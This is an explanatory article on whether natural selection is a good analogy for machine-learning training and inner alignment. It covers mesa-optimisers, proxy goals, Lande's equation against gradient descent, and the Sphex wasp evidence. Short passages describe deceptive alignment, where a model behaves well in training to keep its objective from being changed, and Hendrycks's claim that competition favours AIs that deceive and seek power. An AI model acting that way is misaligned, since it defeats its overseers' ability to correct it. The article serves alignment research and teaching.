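# Evolution as an analogy for machine learning: natural selection, the human brain and trained models

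## What the analogy claims and the terms it uses

The evolution analogy in AI alignment compares natural selection to the training of machine-learning models. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the analogy's standard form, natural selection favoured genes that spread, but the humans it produced mostly do not set out to spread their genes. They want food, love and status, which used to go along with leaving descendants. Developers likewise train a model by favouring whatever scores well on some measure. The resulting model may pursue something that merely went along with a good score in training, and it may keep pursuing that thing in conditions where it no longer goes along with a good score.

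People who use the analogy take it as a warning that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about behaviour afterwards. How well the analogy supports that warning depends on what happened in human evolution and what happens in machine learning.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) describe the process in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. An organism produces offspring with the same design as its own, but occasionally a mutation, which is a random change, alters that design. Most mutations damage it, but a few raise the average rate at which the design reproduces, and over the generations those variants replace the alternatives. Repeated many times, this process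 can produce organs as intricate as the vertebrate eye without a designer or foresight. Chance also spreads some useless mutations through a whole population, but it does not produce such complex organs on its own.

Selection favours genes that spread through their bearers' children, and also genes that spread because their bearers help relatives, who are likelier than strangers to carry the same genes. Biologists use the term inclusive genetic fitness for an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through those of its relatives. A full sister has a relatedness of one half. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), this figure counts only the genes that vary within the breeding population, and a sister has a 50% chance of sharing any one of those variants. Chimpanzees share about 95% of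 a human's genes, but that overlap does not count towards relatedness.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, works on numbers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Its developers choose a loss function, which measures how badly the network does on a set of training data. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, takes the sorting of cat and dog photographs as an example. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn these into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The further its outputs lie from the correct labels, the larger the loss. The algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight (the gradient) and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

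$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the loss and ε for the step size. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 5, and its loss is (θ − 3)². The gradient is 4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 4.6, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The same rule applies to large models, which have billions of weights. In reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives a reward, training increases the expected reward instead of reducing a loss.

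The rule does not depend on why a network produces an output. If all the dogs in the training photographs happen to be white, a network that labels every white animal a dog gets a low loss.

### Optimisers and objectives

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that searches through possible lines of play fits this definition, and so does gradient descent, which searches through settings of the weights.

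A bottle cap reliably holds water in, but it is not an optimiser, because it runs no search. Its designer optimised it by searching among possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the difference lies in internal structure rather than behaviour, since any object's behaviour can be described as maximising some objective. A bottle cap, for example, maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this description is uninformative.

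Systems that act without searching follow heuristics, rules that map situations to actions. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an insect that mates with anything bearing a red dot, and so would try to mate with the Japanese flag. He contrasts the insect with himself. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out how to satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, without an evolved rule for doing so.

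Training can involve two optimisers. The base optimiser is the process that selects or adjusts the learned system, and the base objective is the criterion it uses. If the learned system is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, and they call the objective of its search the mesa-objective. They use *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*, to mean one level down instead of one level up. A network is a mesa-optimiser when the algorithm it runs is a search. The term refers to the network itself, not to a small agent inside it. A network that runs only heuristics has no mesa-objective.

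Developers choose the base objective. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective, and Hubinger and colleagues show why in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the model finds the best policy for its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The policy π is the model's way of acting, and 𝔼 denotes an expected value. On the left, the base optimiser picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. On the right, the model picks its policy using the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the score on the left only through the model's behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same score.

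Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which during training is indistinguishable from a reward of 1 for reaching something red. In new mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent may go to the doors, as the base objective requires, or it may go just as skillfully to the red objects. They call an agent that goes to the red objects pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective agreed with the base objective on the training data but does not agree in all later conditions. An agent that got lost in the new mazes would be less worrying, since it would have lost its competence as well as its goal.

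Redness is a proxy in this example, meaning something that correlated with the base objective during training and that the agent pursues instead. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a less arbitrary proxy, in which a cleaning robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. The robot scores well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "inner alignment" for matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, and "outer alignment" for matching the base objective to what the programmers wanted. The evolution analogy concerns inner alignment. Evolution has no parallel to outer alignment, because nobody chose fitness in the hope of getting something else.

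| Term | In evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimiser | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Base objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | A loss function or a reward |
| What changes | The genome | The weights |
| Product | An organism | A trained model |
| Mesa-optimiser | A human brain | A trained model that itself searches, if training produces one |
| Mesa-objective | Food, love, status and the like | Whatever objective that search uses |

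The evolutionary column describes things that exist, but whether gradient descent produces mesa-optimisers is an empirical question. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of concrete examples. They expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

### Evolution in the 2019 paper

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the distinction between the two objectives. They write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness in some environment. Most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. Humans also run goal-directed searches in their brains, which lets them do things wholly new to the evolutionary process, such as building computers. But humans tend not to care how common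 their alleles (gene variants) are in the population, so when they pursue their own goals in new ways, they can do very badly in terms of inclusive genetic fitness. One possible example in the paper is the decision not to have children.

In a footnote to this passage, the authors concede that the situation with evolution is more complicated than they have presented it, and write that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative way of explaining the concepts and, "to some extent, an existence proof".

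As an explanation, the analogy only has to be vivid, but as an existence proof it has to be correct about humans. Even then, it shows only that an optimisation process once produced an optimiser with a different objective. One case does not show how often this happens, or that gradient descent shares the features of natural selection that caused the mismatch. The more careful arguments promised in the footnote do appear later in the paper, though it again uses evolution as an illustration in modelling when search is worthwhile and in explaining why humans do not value fitness for its own sake.

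### Where the idea came from

The biological half of the analogy is older than the concern with AI. Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection built mechanisms over many generations, and those mechanisms govern behaviour now. Selection cannot adjust what an individual does on a given day. Their example is a woman, Susan, salting her eggs. They argued that one should ask what mechanism, if any, produces a liking for salt and how that mechanism met the body's needs in the Pleistocene, and that it is a mistake to ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. They allowed that some evolved mechanisms probably do work by seeking goals, but goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They acknowledged that some of their colleagues held somewhat contrary views.

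Yudkowsky adopted the distinction in November 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from the 1992 sentence and compares evolved traits to a Phillips screwdriver, which will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, whatever its designer intended. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asks why brains capable of planning did not evolve with fitness as their only goal, and describes human motives as "a thousand shards of desire". Neither essay draws a lesson for machine learning.

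Tooby and Cosmides, whom Yudkowsky uses as a source, thought that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" was probably impossible to build into any computational system. Yudkowsky thought it was possible in principle, but not for a process that cannot redesign a brain wholesale. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, humans fail to value fitness partly because fitness is a peculiar goal, and a developer with a more tractable objective might not have the same problem. If Yudkowsky is right, the cause is how selection works, and the question is whether gradient descent works in a similar way.

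The analogy was extended to AI in informal writing. The entry on mesa-optimisation on the forum LessWrong traces a similar idea to "'friendly' humans?", a thread Wei Dai started in 2003 on the SL4 mailing list. The entry also lists an older name, "optimization daemons", and Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Optimization daemons*, which probably dates from 2016. There he called humans daemons of natural selection, meaning optimisers that formed inside a system under heavy optimisation pressure. He feared that a general AI, while optimising some internal part of itself, might produce a daemon of its own, with a goal that had only correlated with the AI's. Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the term because they thought it potentially misleading, since it came out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. The analogy remained in use after they dropped the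 term.

By 2026 the analogy was being used in university teaching. Hanada's lecture notes, which grew out of an introductory course at Queen Mary University of London, present humans as the "famous example" of a mesa-optimiser. Hanada explains that evolution optimised humans for leaving more offspring, while humans act on objectives such as pleasure, love and curiosity. The two agreed in the environment where humans evolved, but no longer do. Hanada then turns directly to deceptive alignment, in which a model that understands it is in training behaves well so that training will not change its objective. The passage includes no equivalent of the 2019 footnote.

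### Literal selection among AI systems

The analogy is easily confused with a separate claim, that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection in the literal sense. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this will happen as companies and armies compete. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which involves genes: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and variants propagate at different rates. He argues that AI meets these conditions because agents will differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones and reuse the architectures and data that worked, and some systems will find more users and imitators than others. He sees the same pattern in web browsers, where Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on Chrome's underlying technology.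 He expects competition among AI agents to favour those that deceive and seek power, since an agent whose only rule is not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.

Under the analogy, gradient descent corresponds to selection within a training run, and the fear is that the resulting model will not have the criterion that shaped it as a goal. Hendrycks instead describes selection acting on whole populations of AI systems, with propagation as the criterion. He fears that the surviving systems will be too good at propagating, whether or not any of them represents propagation as a goal. The two claims are independent. Proof that gradient descent bears no resemblance to natural selection would not affect Hendrycks's argument, because he needs only competition and copying. His claim has its own critical literature, including *The Selfish Machine*, in which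 Boudry and Friederich examine the power and limits of natural selection as a guide to advanced AI.

### Three questions for each case

Evidence from nine areas bears on the analogy, as distinct from Hendrycks's claim: the comparison of selection with gradient descent, insects and rats, simulated populations, the human brain, birth rates, human culture, selective breeding, small trained networks and language models. The same three questions arise in each area.

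1. **What does the selecting, and on what criterion?** A dog breeder has a criterion in mind and can change it next season. Natural selection has no such person behind it.

2. **Does the product follow fixed heuristics, or does it search for ways to reach a goal?** Only a product that searches can have a mesa-objective. Success in familiar conditions does not reveal which kind it is, as the bottle cap shows, so the useful evidence comes from a look inside or from behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

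3. **What would the analogy have predicted about the product, and was it right?** The prediction has to be definite enough to fail. In the red-door maze, the analogy would lead one to expect an agent that goes after red objects, and an agent that walked to the blue doors would count against it.

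## A breeding population and a network in training, compared step by step

The analogy treats natural selection as a base optimiser, like gradient descent in training. Biologists have a formula for a single step of selection and computer scientists have one for a single step of gradient descent, so the two steps can be compared directly.

### One generation and one training step

In gradient descent, each step moves the weights θ against the slope of the loss J:

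$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}$$

Lande's equation, named after the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande, gives the change in a population over one generation of selection:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here z̄ is the population's average traits, such as mean leg length and mean arm length in a population of monkeys, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages from one generation to the next. The selection gradient β has one entry per trait. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, defines the entries as partial regression coefficients, so each measures how relative fitness changes with its trait while the other traits stay the same. With a single trait, β is also the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness against the mean trait, according to the review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*. β corresponds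 to the gradient of the loss with the sign reversed, because selection favours higher fitness and training favours lower loss.

G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries measure how much heritable variation each trait has. The other entries measure how far the genes that raise one trait also raise another.

The equation includes variation because selection works by changing who reproduces. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives this from the Price equation, a bookkeeping identity for changes in averages. The change in a trait's mean due to selection equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. Suppose half the monkeys have 40 cm legs and half have 42 cm legs, offspring inherit leg length exactly,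 and the long-legged monkeys leave 10% more offspring than average while the others leave 10% fewer. The variance is 1 cm², the slope is 0.1 per cm, and the mean rises by 0.1 cm, from 41 to 41.1 cm. If all the monkeys had 41 cm legs, the mean would stay at 41 cm, however useful longer legs might be.

With two traits, the covariances start to matter. Suppose selection favours longer legs and, less strongly, shorter arms, so that β is (0.5, −0.2). Measure both traits in units that give each a genetic variance of 1, and let their covariance be 0.8, because many of the same genes lengthen both limbs. Then

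$$\Delta\bar{z} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 \\ 0.20 \end{pmatrix}$$

The arms get longer, although selection favors shorter ones. A plant-breeding study, *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, splits such responses into a direct part, which comes from a trait's own variance, and an indirect part, which comes from its covariances with other traits. For the arms, the direct part is −0.20 and the indirect part is +0.40. A plain gradient step with a rate of 1 would have changed the two traits by (0.5, −0.2).

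*Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* calls the direction in which a population varies most a "line of least evolutionary resistance". In the example, that direction is towards limbs that are all longer or all shorter. Selection acts on the sum of the two lengths with a strength of 0.3 and on their difference with a strength of 0.7, but the sum changes by 0.54 and the difference by only 0.14. G can deflect a step a long way from the direction in which fitness rises fastest, but it cannot turn the step towards lower fitness. To a first approximation, the step here raises the logarithm of mean fitness by 0.13, compared with 0.29 for the plain gradient step.

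The contrast with gradient descent is partly an artefact of comparing traits with weights, which are more like genes. A network's behaviours are more like traits. Suppose a network has two weights, and its first behaviour equals w₁ while its second equals 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂. Suppose also that the loss would fall if the first behaviour rose and the second fell, with slopes of 0.5 and −0.2 as before. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes w₁ by 0.34 and w₂ by −0.12. The behaviours then change by 0.34 and 0.20, exactly as the limbs did. The second behaviour rises, even though lowering it would reduce the loss, because it shares w₁ with the first.

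Selection and gradient descent both produce by-products, so the presence of a trait in an animal or a behaviour in a model is weak evidence that the base objective favoured it.

Lande's equation is an idealisation. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* assumes, among other things, an infinite sexual population and traits that depend on very many genes, each of tiny effect. It also notes that biologists often find no change where they expected some, or find change in the opposite direction, because the trait they studied was correlated with others they had not measured.

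### How much the shared formula shows

Frank goes further and puts natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms into a single formula:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The force f is usually the slope of performance. The matrix M rescales it, b contains the changes that do not come directly from f, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix. In plain gradient descent, M scales every direction equally. In Newton's method, an older optimisation technique, M is based on the curvature of the loss. Adam, a common algorithm for training neural networks, uses a running record of past gradients to rescale the update for each weight and to add a momentum term to b.

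On this account, Lande's equation is a gradient step with an unusual M. This description is correct but not very informative, because the law applies to any change. Frank writes that it "is not an empirical hypothesis", since it only sorts change into parts. He also fits it to Bayesian updating and to Kalman filters (a method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements), which nobody expects to develop goals of their own. That two processes fit the formula therefore doesn't by itself show that they produce similar things, or that either produces an optimiser.

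### Training a network by mutation

A tighter comparison keeps the network and the loss the same and changes only the method of search. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed the following procedure, in which nobody computes a gradient:

1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers are independent and come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
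2. Compute the loss of the mutated network.
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen by ΔJ, keep the mutation with probability e^(−kΔJ) and otherwise go back to the old weights. The constant k sets how strict the test is.

Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as the mutations become very small, the weights move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{k\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \text{noise}$$

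This is gradient descent with a learning rate of kσ²/2, plus random jitter. Mutations in opposite directions are equally likely, but the test rejects more of the uphill ones, so the surviving mutations point downhill on average.

In the earlier example of a single weight at 5 with a loss of (θ − 3)², the gradient is 4. With σ = 0.01 and k = 1, the learning rate is 0.00005, and the weight moves towards 3 by an average of about 0.0002 per attempt. A typical mutation is fifty times larger than that, so the weight's path varies a lot between runs, and only the average over many runs corresponds to noiseless gradient descent. If the test is as strict as possible and rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step has the same length however steep the slope is, and practitioners call a version of this clipped gradient descent.

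Whitelam and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a sine curve to see whether the result holds for mutations of a realistic size. In a network with one hidden layer and 90 weights, individual runs by mutation scattered around the gradient-descent path, and the average of 1,000 runs lay close to it. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. A third test used a less strict rule for accepting mutations. Single runs then looked little like the gradient-descent path, but the average of 1,000 runs still roughly followed it.

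The paper states that the result holds only if the mutations are small and the loss is a fixed, deterministic function of the weights. With larger mutations, the procedure can still learn but no longer follows gradient descent, and with very large ones it does not learn in any reasonable time. Schemes that also mutate the network's wiring do not correspond to simple gradient descent. The procedure does not need a population, since one network can be mutated and tested repeatedly.

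Whitelam and colleagues conclude that, where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which generalise in the same way. This is the best mathematical support for the analogy, and it answers the objection that blind trial and error must give quite different results from a method that calculates which way is downhill. But the mutation procedure is very different from a breeding population, because it has one individual at a time, no sex, no competitors and a loss that never changes. The 2021 published version of *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* extends one point to populations. Since the average mutated network matches gradient descent, some individual networks must have a lower loss than gradient descent reaches, so an algorithm that periodically replaces the rest with copies of the best could compete with it.

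### Where the two procedures part

A mutation is a random step, and in a large network nearly all random steps are almost perpendicular to the gradient. In a network with 7,489 weights, a random step typically has only about 1/87 of its length along the gradient. Testing whether to keep or reject the mutation then gives at most one bit of information, while computing the gradient once gives 7,489 slopes, one for each weight. A natural population gains more than one bit per generation because many individuals live and die at once, but each individual gets only one overall result for its whole genome.

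This makes gradient descent much faster and more thorough. In a finite population, a mutation with a tiny effect on reproduction spreads or disappears mostly by chance, whereas gradient descent can act on tiny slopes in millions of weights at once. We would therefore expect a trained model to fit its loss more closely than an animal fits its environment. The extra precision does not help in a case like the maze with red doors. No slope leads from one goal to the other, and even a perfectly measured gradient contains no information about which goal the model has.

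The noise also differs. Whitelam and colleagues' mutations disturb each weight independently. Developers usually compute the gradient on a small random batch of the data at each step, which makes the method "stochastic". An unrepresentative batch shifts many weights together. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, describe this batch noise as part of the reason the method finds solutions good enough for the whole dataset. Two procedures with the same average path could therefore settle on different solutions, which might behave differently on new data.

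A population also contains many genotypes at once, while a model in training has one set of weights at each step. Selection averages over existing variants and can change the population only in traits with heritable variation. Gradient descent can calculate the effect of changing the weights without needing a network that already has those changes. A population can also keep several variants indefinitely or split into two species that evolve separately, whereas a single training run ends with one set of weights, however many copies of the model its developer deploys.

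In sexual reproduction, recombination shuffles the genes of two parents into each child. Over the generations, a gene appears alongside many different sets of other genes, so selection tends to favour genes that work well in many combinations. An arrangement that works only when dozens of rare genes are present together breaks up in the next generation. Gradient descent adjusts each weight to suit the current values of all the others and never shuffles them, so a network can accumulate arrangements of thousands of finely matched weights. This may make a network's internal workings more tangled than an evolved organism's, though recombination has no obvious bearing on whether the resulting organism or network has a goal.

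Fitness also changes with the environment and with competitors. The standard example is the sex ratio. When males are scarce, the average son leaves more children than the average daughter, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Genes for producing sons then spread until males are no longer scarce and the advantage disappears. These genes therefore have no fixed fitness. Whitelam and colleagues' proof does not cover such cases because it requires a fixed loss, which most training on a fixed dataset has. The closest counterpart in machine learning is self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself that improve as it does.

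Because the criterion for fitness changes with the environment, an organism that does badly today may have been well adapted to an environment that has since disappeared, rather than poorly adapted from the start. Only the well-adapted organism whose environment changed resembles a model that meets new conditions after deployment. Developers, like breeders, can also revise the criterion when they dislike the results.

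The last difference is that gradient descent directly changes the weights that compute a model's behaviour, while selection changes a genome. The genome has to build a brain from limited information, and the brain then goes on learning. Neither Lande's equation nor the work of Whitelam and colleagues includes this later learning.

### Whether selection has an objective at all

All of this assumes that selection has something like a base objective. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, begins its case against the analogy by denying this, arguing that evolution is not a person and does not have goals. But the essay also restates the analogy without the word "goal", treating evolution as analogous to a loss function. The argument is then that humans do not want to minimise that loss function, so an AI will not want to minimise the one used to train it. The essay finds no fundamental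 problem with this version, but rejects the analogy on other grounds.

The repair works because gradient descent is a rule for changing numbers and, like natural selection, has no goals. The term "base objective" requires only a criterion that determines which changes persist, and both processes have one.

Developers write down a loss function before training starts and can evaluate it for any set of weights, including ones that training never reaches. In the Price equation, by contrast, Frank defines relative fitness as the rate at which each type actually grew, so the statement that selection favours the fitter types is true whatever happens and predicts nothing. The statement becomes predictive when biologists separately estimate how a trait affects survival and reproduction, as they do when they measure β, but the estimate holds only for a particular population at a particular time. Selection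 has a criterion at each step, but where fitness depends on competitors there may be no single quantity that rises from step to step. Whether fitness is the target of selection or only a measure of its strength matters most in judging human birth rates.

A second objection, made in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, is that selection acts on the Mendelian gene, the unit by which parents pass on traits, rather than the molecular gene, a stretch of DNA. According to the essay, people who use the analogy often describe a gene's goal as making as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. If those copies were what counted, animals could gain enormously by packing extra copies of the genome into each cell, using few extra resources. They do not do this, and human red blood cells discard their nuclei altogether. An organism full of surplus DNA is still unfit if it has no offspring.

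This changes what would count as a human who shares the base objective. If the objective is to multiply a molecule, humans seem not to share it at all, because nobody feels an urge to do that. But many people want children who take after them, and the essay argues that passing on traits in this way is exactly what propagating one's genes means. It concludes that humans are somewhat aligned with the criterion that produced them.

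The correction is sound biology and fits the definition of inclusive genetic fitness, with one exception that the essay mentions in a footnote. Some stretches of DNA, called transposable elements, spread by copying themselves within a genome, so the line between the two kinds of gene is not perfectly sharp. Even with the correction, wanting children is different from wanting as many descendants as possible. One commenter on the essay praised the point about genes and replied that people's actual reproduction is easy to measure, and that it is far better than chance and far below the optimum. The commenter thought it was a matter of interpretation whether to call that aligned or misaligned.

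Another commenter argued that the worry about AI does not depend on evolution. Optimising a system with many adjustable parts until it has a low loss does not reveal how it achieves that loss, so one cannot safely infer how it will behave in new conditions. On this view, evolution is one piece of evidence for a general argument, perhaps the central piece, and disputes about genes weaken that evidence but not the argument itself. The reply is fair, but it gives up much of what made the analogy persuasive. The general argument establishes that a model might generalise badly but not how likely this is, which is what people used the human case to judge.

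### Copies, lineages and the 80/20 example

People who agree on the facts can still judge a behaviour differently if they choose different units. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, draft of November 2026) gives a clear example. The paper is about AI agents that people copy or discard according to their behaviour, but its mathematics comes from an earlier evolutionary model and would apply equally to animals.

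In each generation, every member of a lineage chooses between two actions. In 80% of generations the environment rewards the first action, and in the other 20% it rewards the second. Members that took the rewarded action each leave the same number of copies, and the rest leave none. A member has the best chance of leaving copies if it always takes the first action. But if every member does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the second.

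Suppose each successful member leaves two copies, and a lineage passes through five generations, four of which reward the first action and one the second. With an 80/20 split, the lineage grows to 1.6 times its size in each of the four generations and shrinks to 0.4 times its size in the other, so it ends up 2.62 times its original size.

| Share taking the first action | One copy's chance of reward | Size of the lineage after five generations |
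|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.10 times |
| 80% | 68% | 2.62 times |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 times |

Brennan and colleagues prove that the best split always matches the frequencies with which the environment rewards the two actions. An observer who took a single copy's own success as the base objective would see a poor optimiser, because the copy is rewarded 68% of the time when it could have been rewarded 80% of the time. Yet the same behaviour maximises the growth of the lineage. Some other apparent mismatches between an organism and its base objective may also arise because the observer has attributed the objective to the wrong unit.

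The proof assumes that the odds stay the same in every generation, and that each generation's outcome is independent of the others and unaffected by the agents' behaviour. It also assumes that all members of a generation face the same outcome, and that those who take the wrong action leave no copies. Finally, it assumes that the lineage is so large that exactly the intended share takes each action.

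Small departures from the second assumption change the answer a good deal. If members that take the first action when the environment rewards the second still keep 10% of their copies, the best share for the first action rises from 80% to about 89%. If they keep 20% or more, every member should take it. If the outcome is common to everyone only half the time and otherwise varies independently from member to member, the best share is about 88%. If it always varies independently, every member should take the first action, and what is best for a copy is also best for the lineage. Splitting helps against risks such as a drought that strikes a whole population, but not against accidents that strike individuals at random.

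Brennan and colleagues also show that the lineages need not contain anything that learns. Suppose there are many lineages, each with its own fixed split, spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After ten generations, eight of which rewarded the first action, the share of surviving agents that take it averages 75%. A Bayesian statistician who started with no opinion about the odds and counted the outcomes would reach the same estimate. The lineages' relative sizes have changed, but their behaviour has not. The population's composition stores the count that an ideal predictor would have to keep in memory.

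Which kind of training this resembles depends on the loss function. If f is the share that takes the first action and m the number of copies each successful member leaves, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$\log m + 0.8\log f + 0.2\log(1-f)$$

Apart from the constant log m, this is the score developers maximise when they train a network to predict outcomes with the standard logarithmic loss. Such a network also learns to answer 80/20. A network trained by reinforcement learning to maximise expected reward would instead learn to take the first action every time. Selection therefore corresponds to training a predictor when risk is shared and all-or-nothing, and to training a reward maximiser when risk is independent.

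## Fixed routines in the digger wasp and goal-seeking in the laboratory rat

An animal that does well may be following heuristics or pursuing a goal. To find out which, experimenters change something in its situation and see how it responds.

### The wasp that repeats its inspection

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the usual example of an animal that only follows a fixed rule. The female digs a burrow and paralyses a cricket with her sting as food for her larvae. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and drags it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again instead of pulling it straight in. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, reported in 1963 that one wasp did this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story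 famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported that one wasp repeated the routine forty times and that every other wasp he tested in that colony was just as stubborn. In a second colony of the same species some distance away, the first wasp he tested repeated it only two or three times before seizing the cricket by its antennae and dragging it straight into the burrow. Sooner or later her neighbours did the same. The next day, in another place, he again found wasps that repeated the routine every time. Fabre, who rejected evolution and thought instincts were fixed, treated the flexible wasps as a minority.

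The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test and got a different result. On each of the days they describe, their wasp stopped making the extra visit after about four to seven repetitions. A 1931 popular science book, which Wooldridge listed among his references, reported Fabre's result and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph. Wooldridge retold only Fabre's, without naming him, so readers could not easily check it.

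Later researchers tested more wasps and related species. Keijzer collects results from Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, among others:

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times, until Fabre stopped |
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, second colony | The first wasp dragged the cricket in after 2 or 3 repetitions |
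| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, one wasp | About 4 to 7 repetitions |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 dragged the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

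Brockmann ran the most systematic of these tests. She put the prey in fifteen positions, 2 to 8 cm from the entrance, in random order. When she retested fourteen of the wasps, four stayed in the loop throughout and five broke out. Keijzer concludes that the evidence was ambiguous from the start and that no researcher who had studied the question would call wasp behaviour either completely fixed or completely variable.

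The counts show that the popular story is wrong, but they do not show that the flexible wasps had a goal. Baerends explained both the loop and the escape from it without assuming a goal. He proposed that a wasp has a hierarchy of internal states, each making a certain set of actions available. A wasp that gets stuck can switch to another action from the same set. A simple rule such as "after several visits, skip the visit" would produce much the same behaviour.

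Repetition is weak evidence against a goal, because the wasp's repeated visit to the burrow may be useful. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation to the danger of prey getting stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so they cannot skip the visit unless they learn to turn outside. Animals also repeat routines when nobody interferes. *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?* (Verplanck, 1955) describes a male stickleback that zigzags up to a female, swims towards his nest, and repeats this until she follows. A fish with the goal of getting her to the nest might do the same.

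Two other observations bear more directly on the question. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times while she was turning round to grab it. The seventh time, she took hold of it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it back with her legs as she turned. Baerends replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that he could change their contents. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once, and he found that a single inspection of a nest determined how many caterpillars the wasp brought to it for the rest of that day and even the next. This takes a good memory, but the wasp could still be following a rule that sets the number of caterpillars according to what she finds in the nest. The behaviour of Teschner's wasp is harder to explain by a rule of this kind, but it was observed in only one wasp.

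Keijzer also suggests that people kept retelling the simple version because the experimenter's complete control over the wasp makes her seem like a mechanism. He cites a 2003 experiment in which moving shapes stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. If he is right, how mindless an animal seems depends partly on what the experimenter is doing to it, so it is a poor guide to what is happening inside the animal.

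### Geese, oversized eggs and plants

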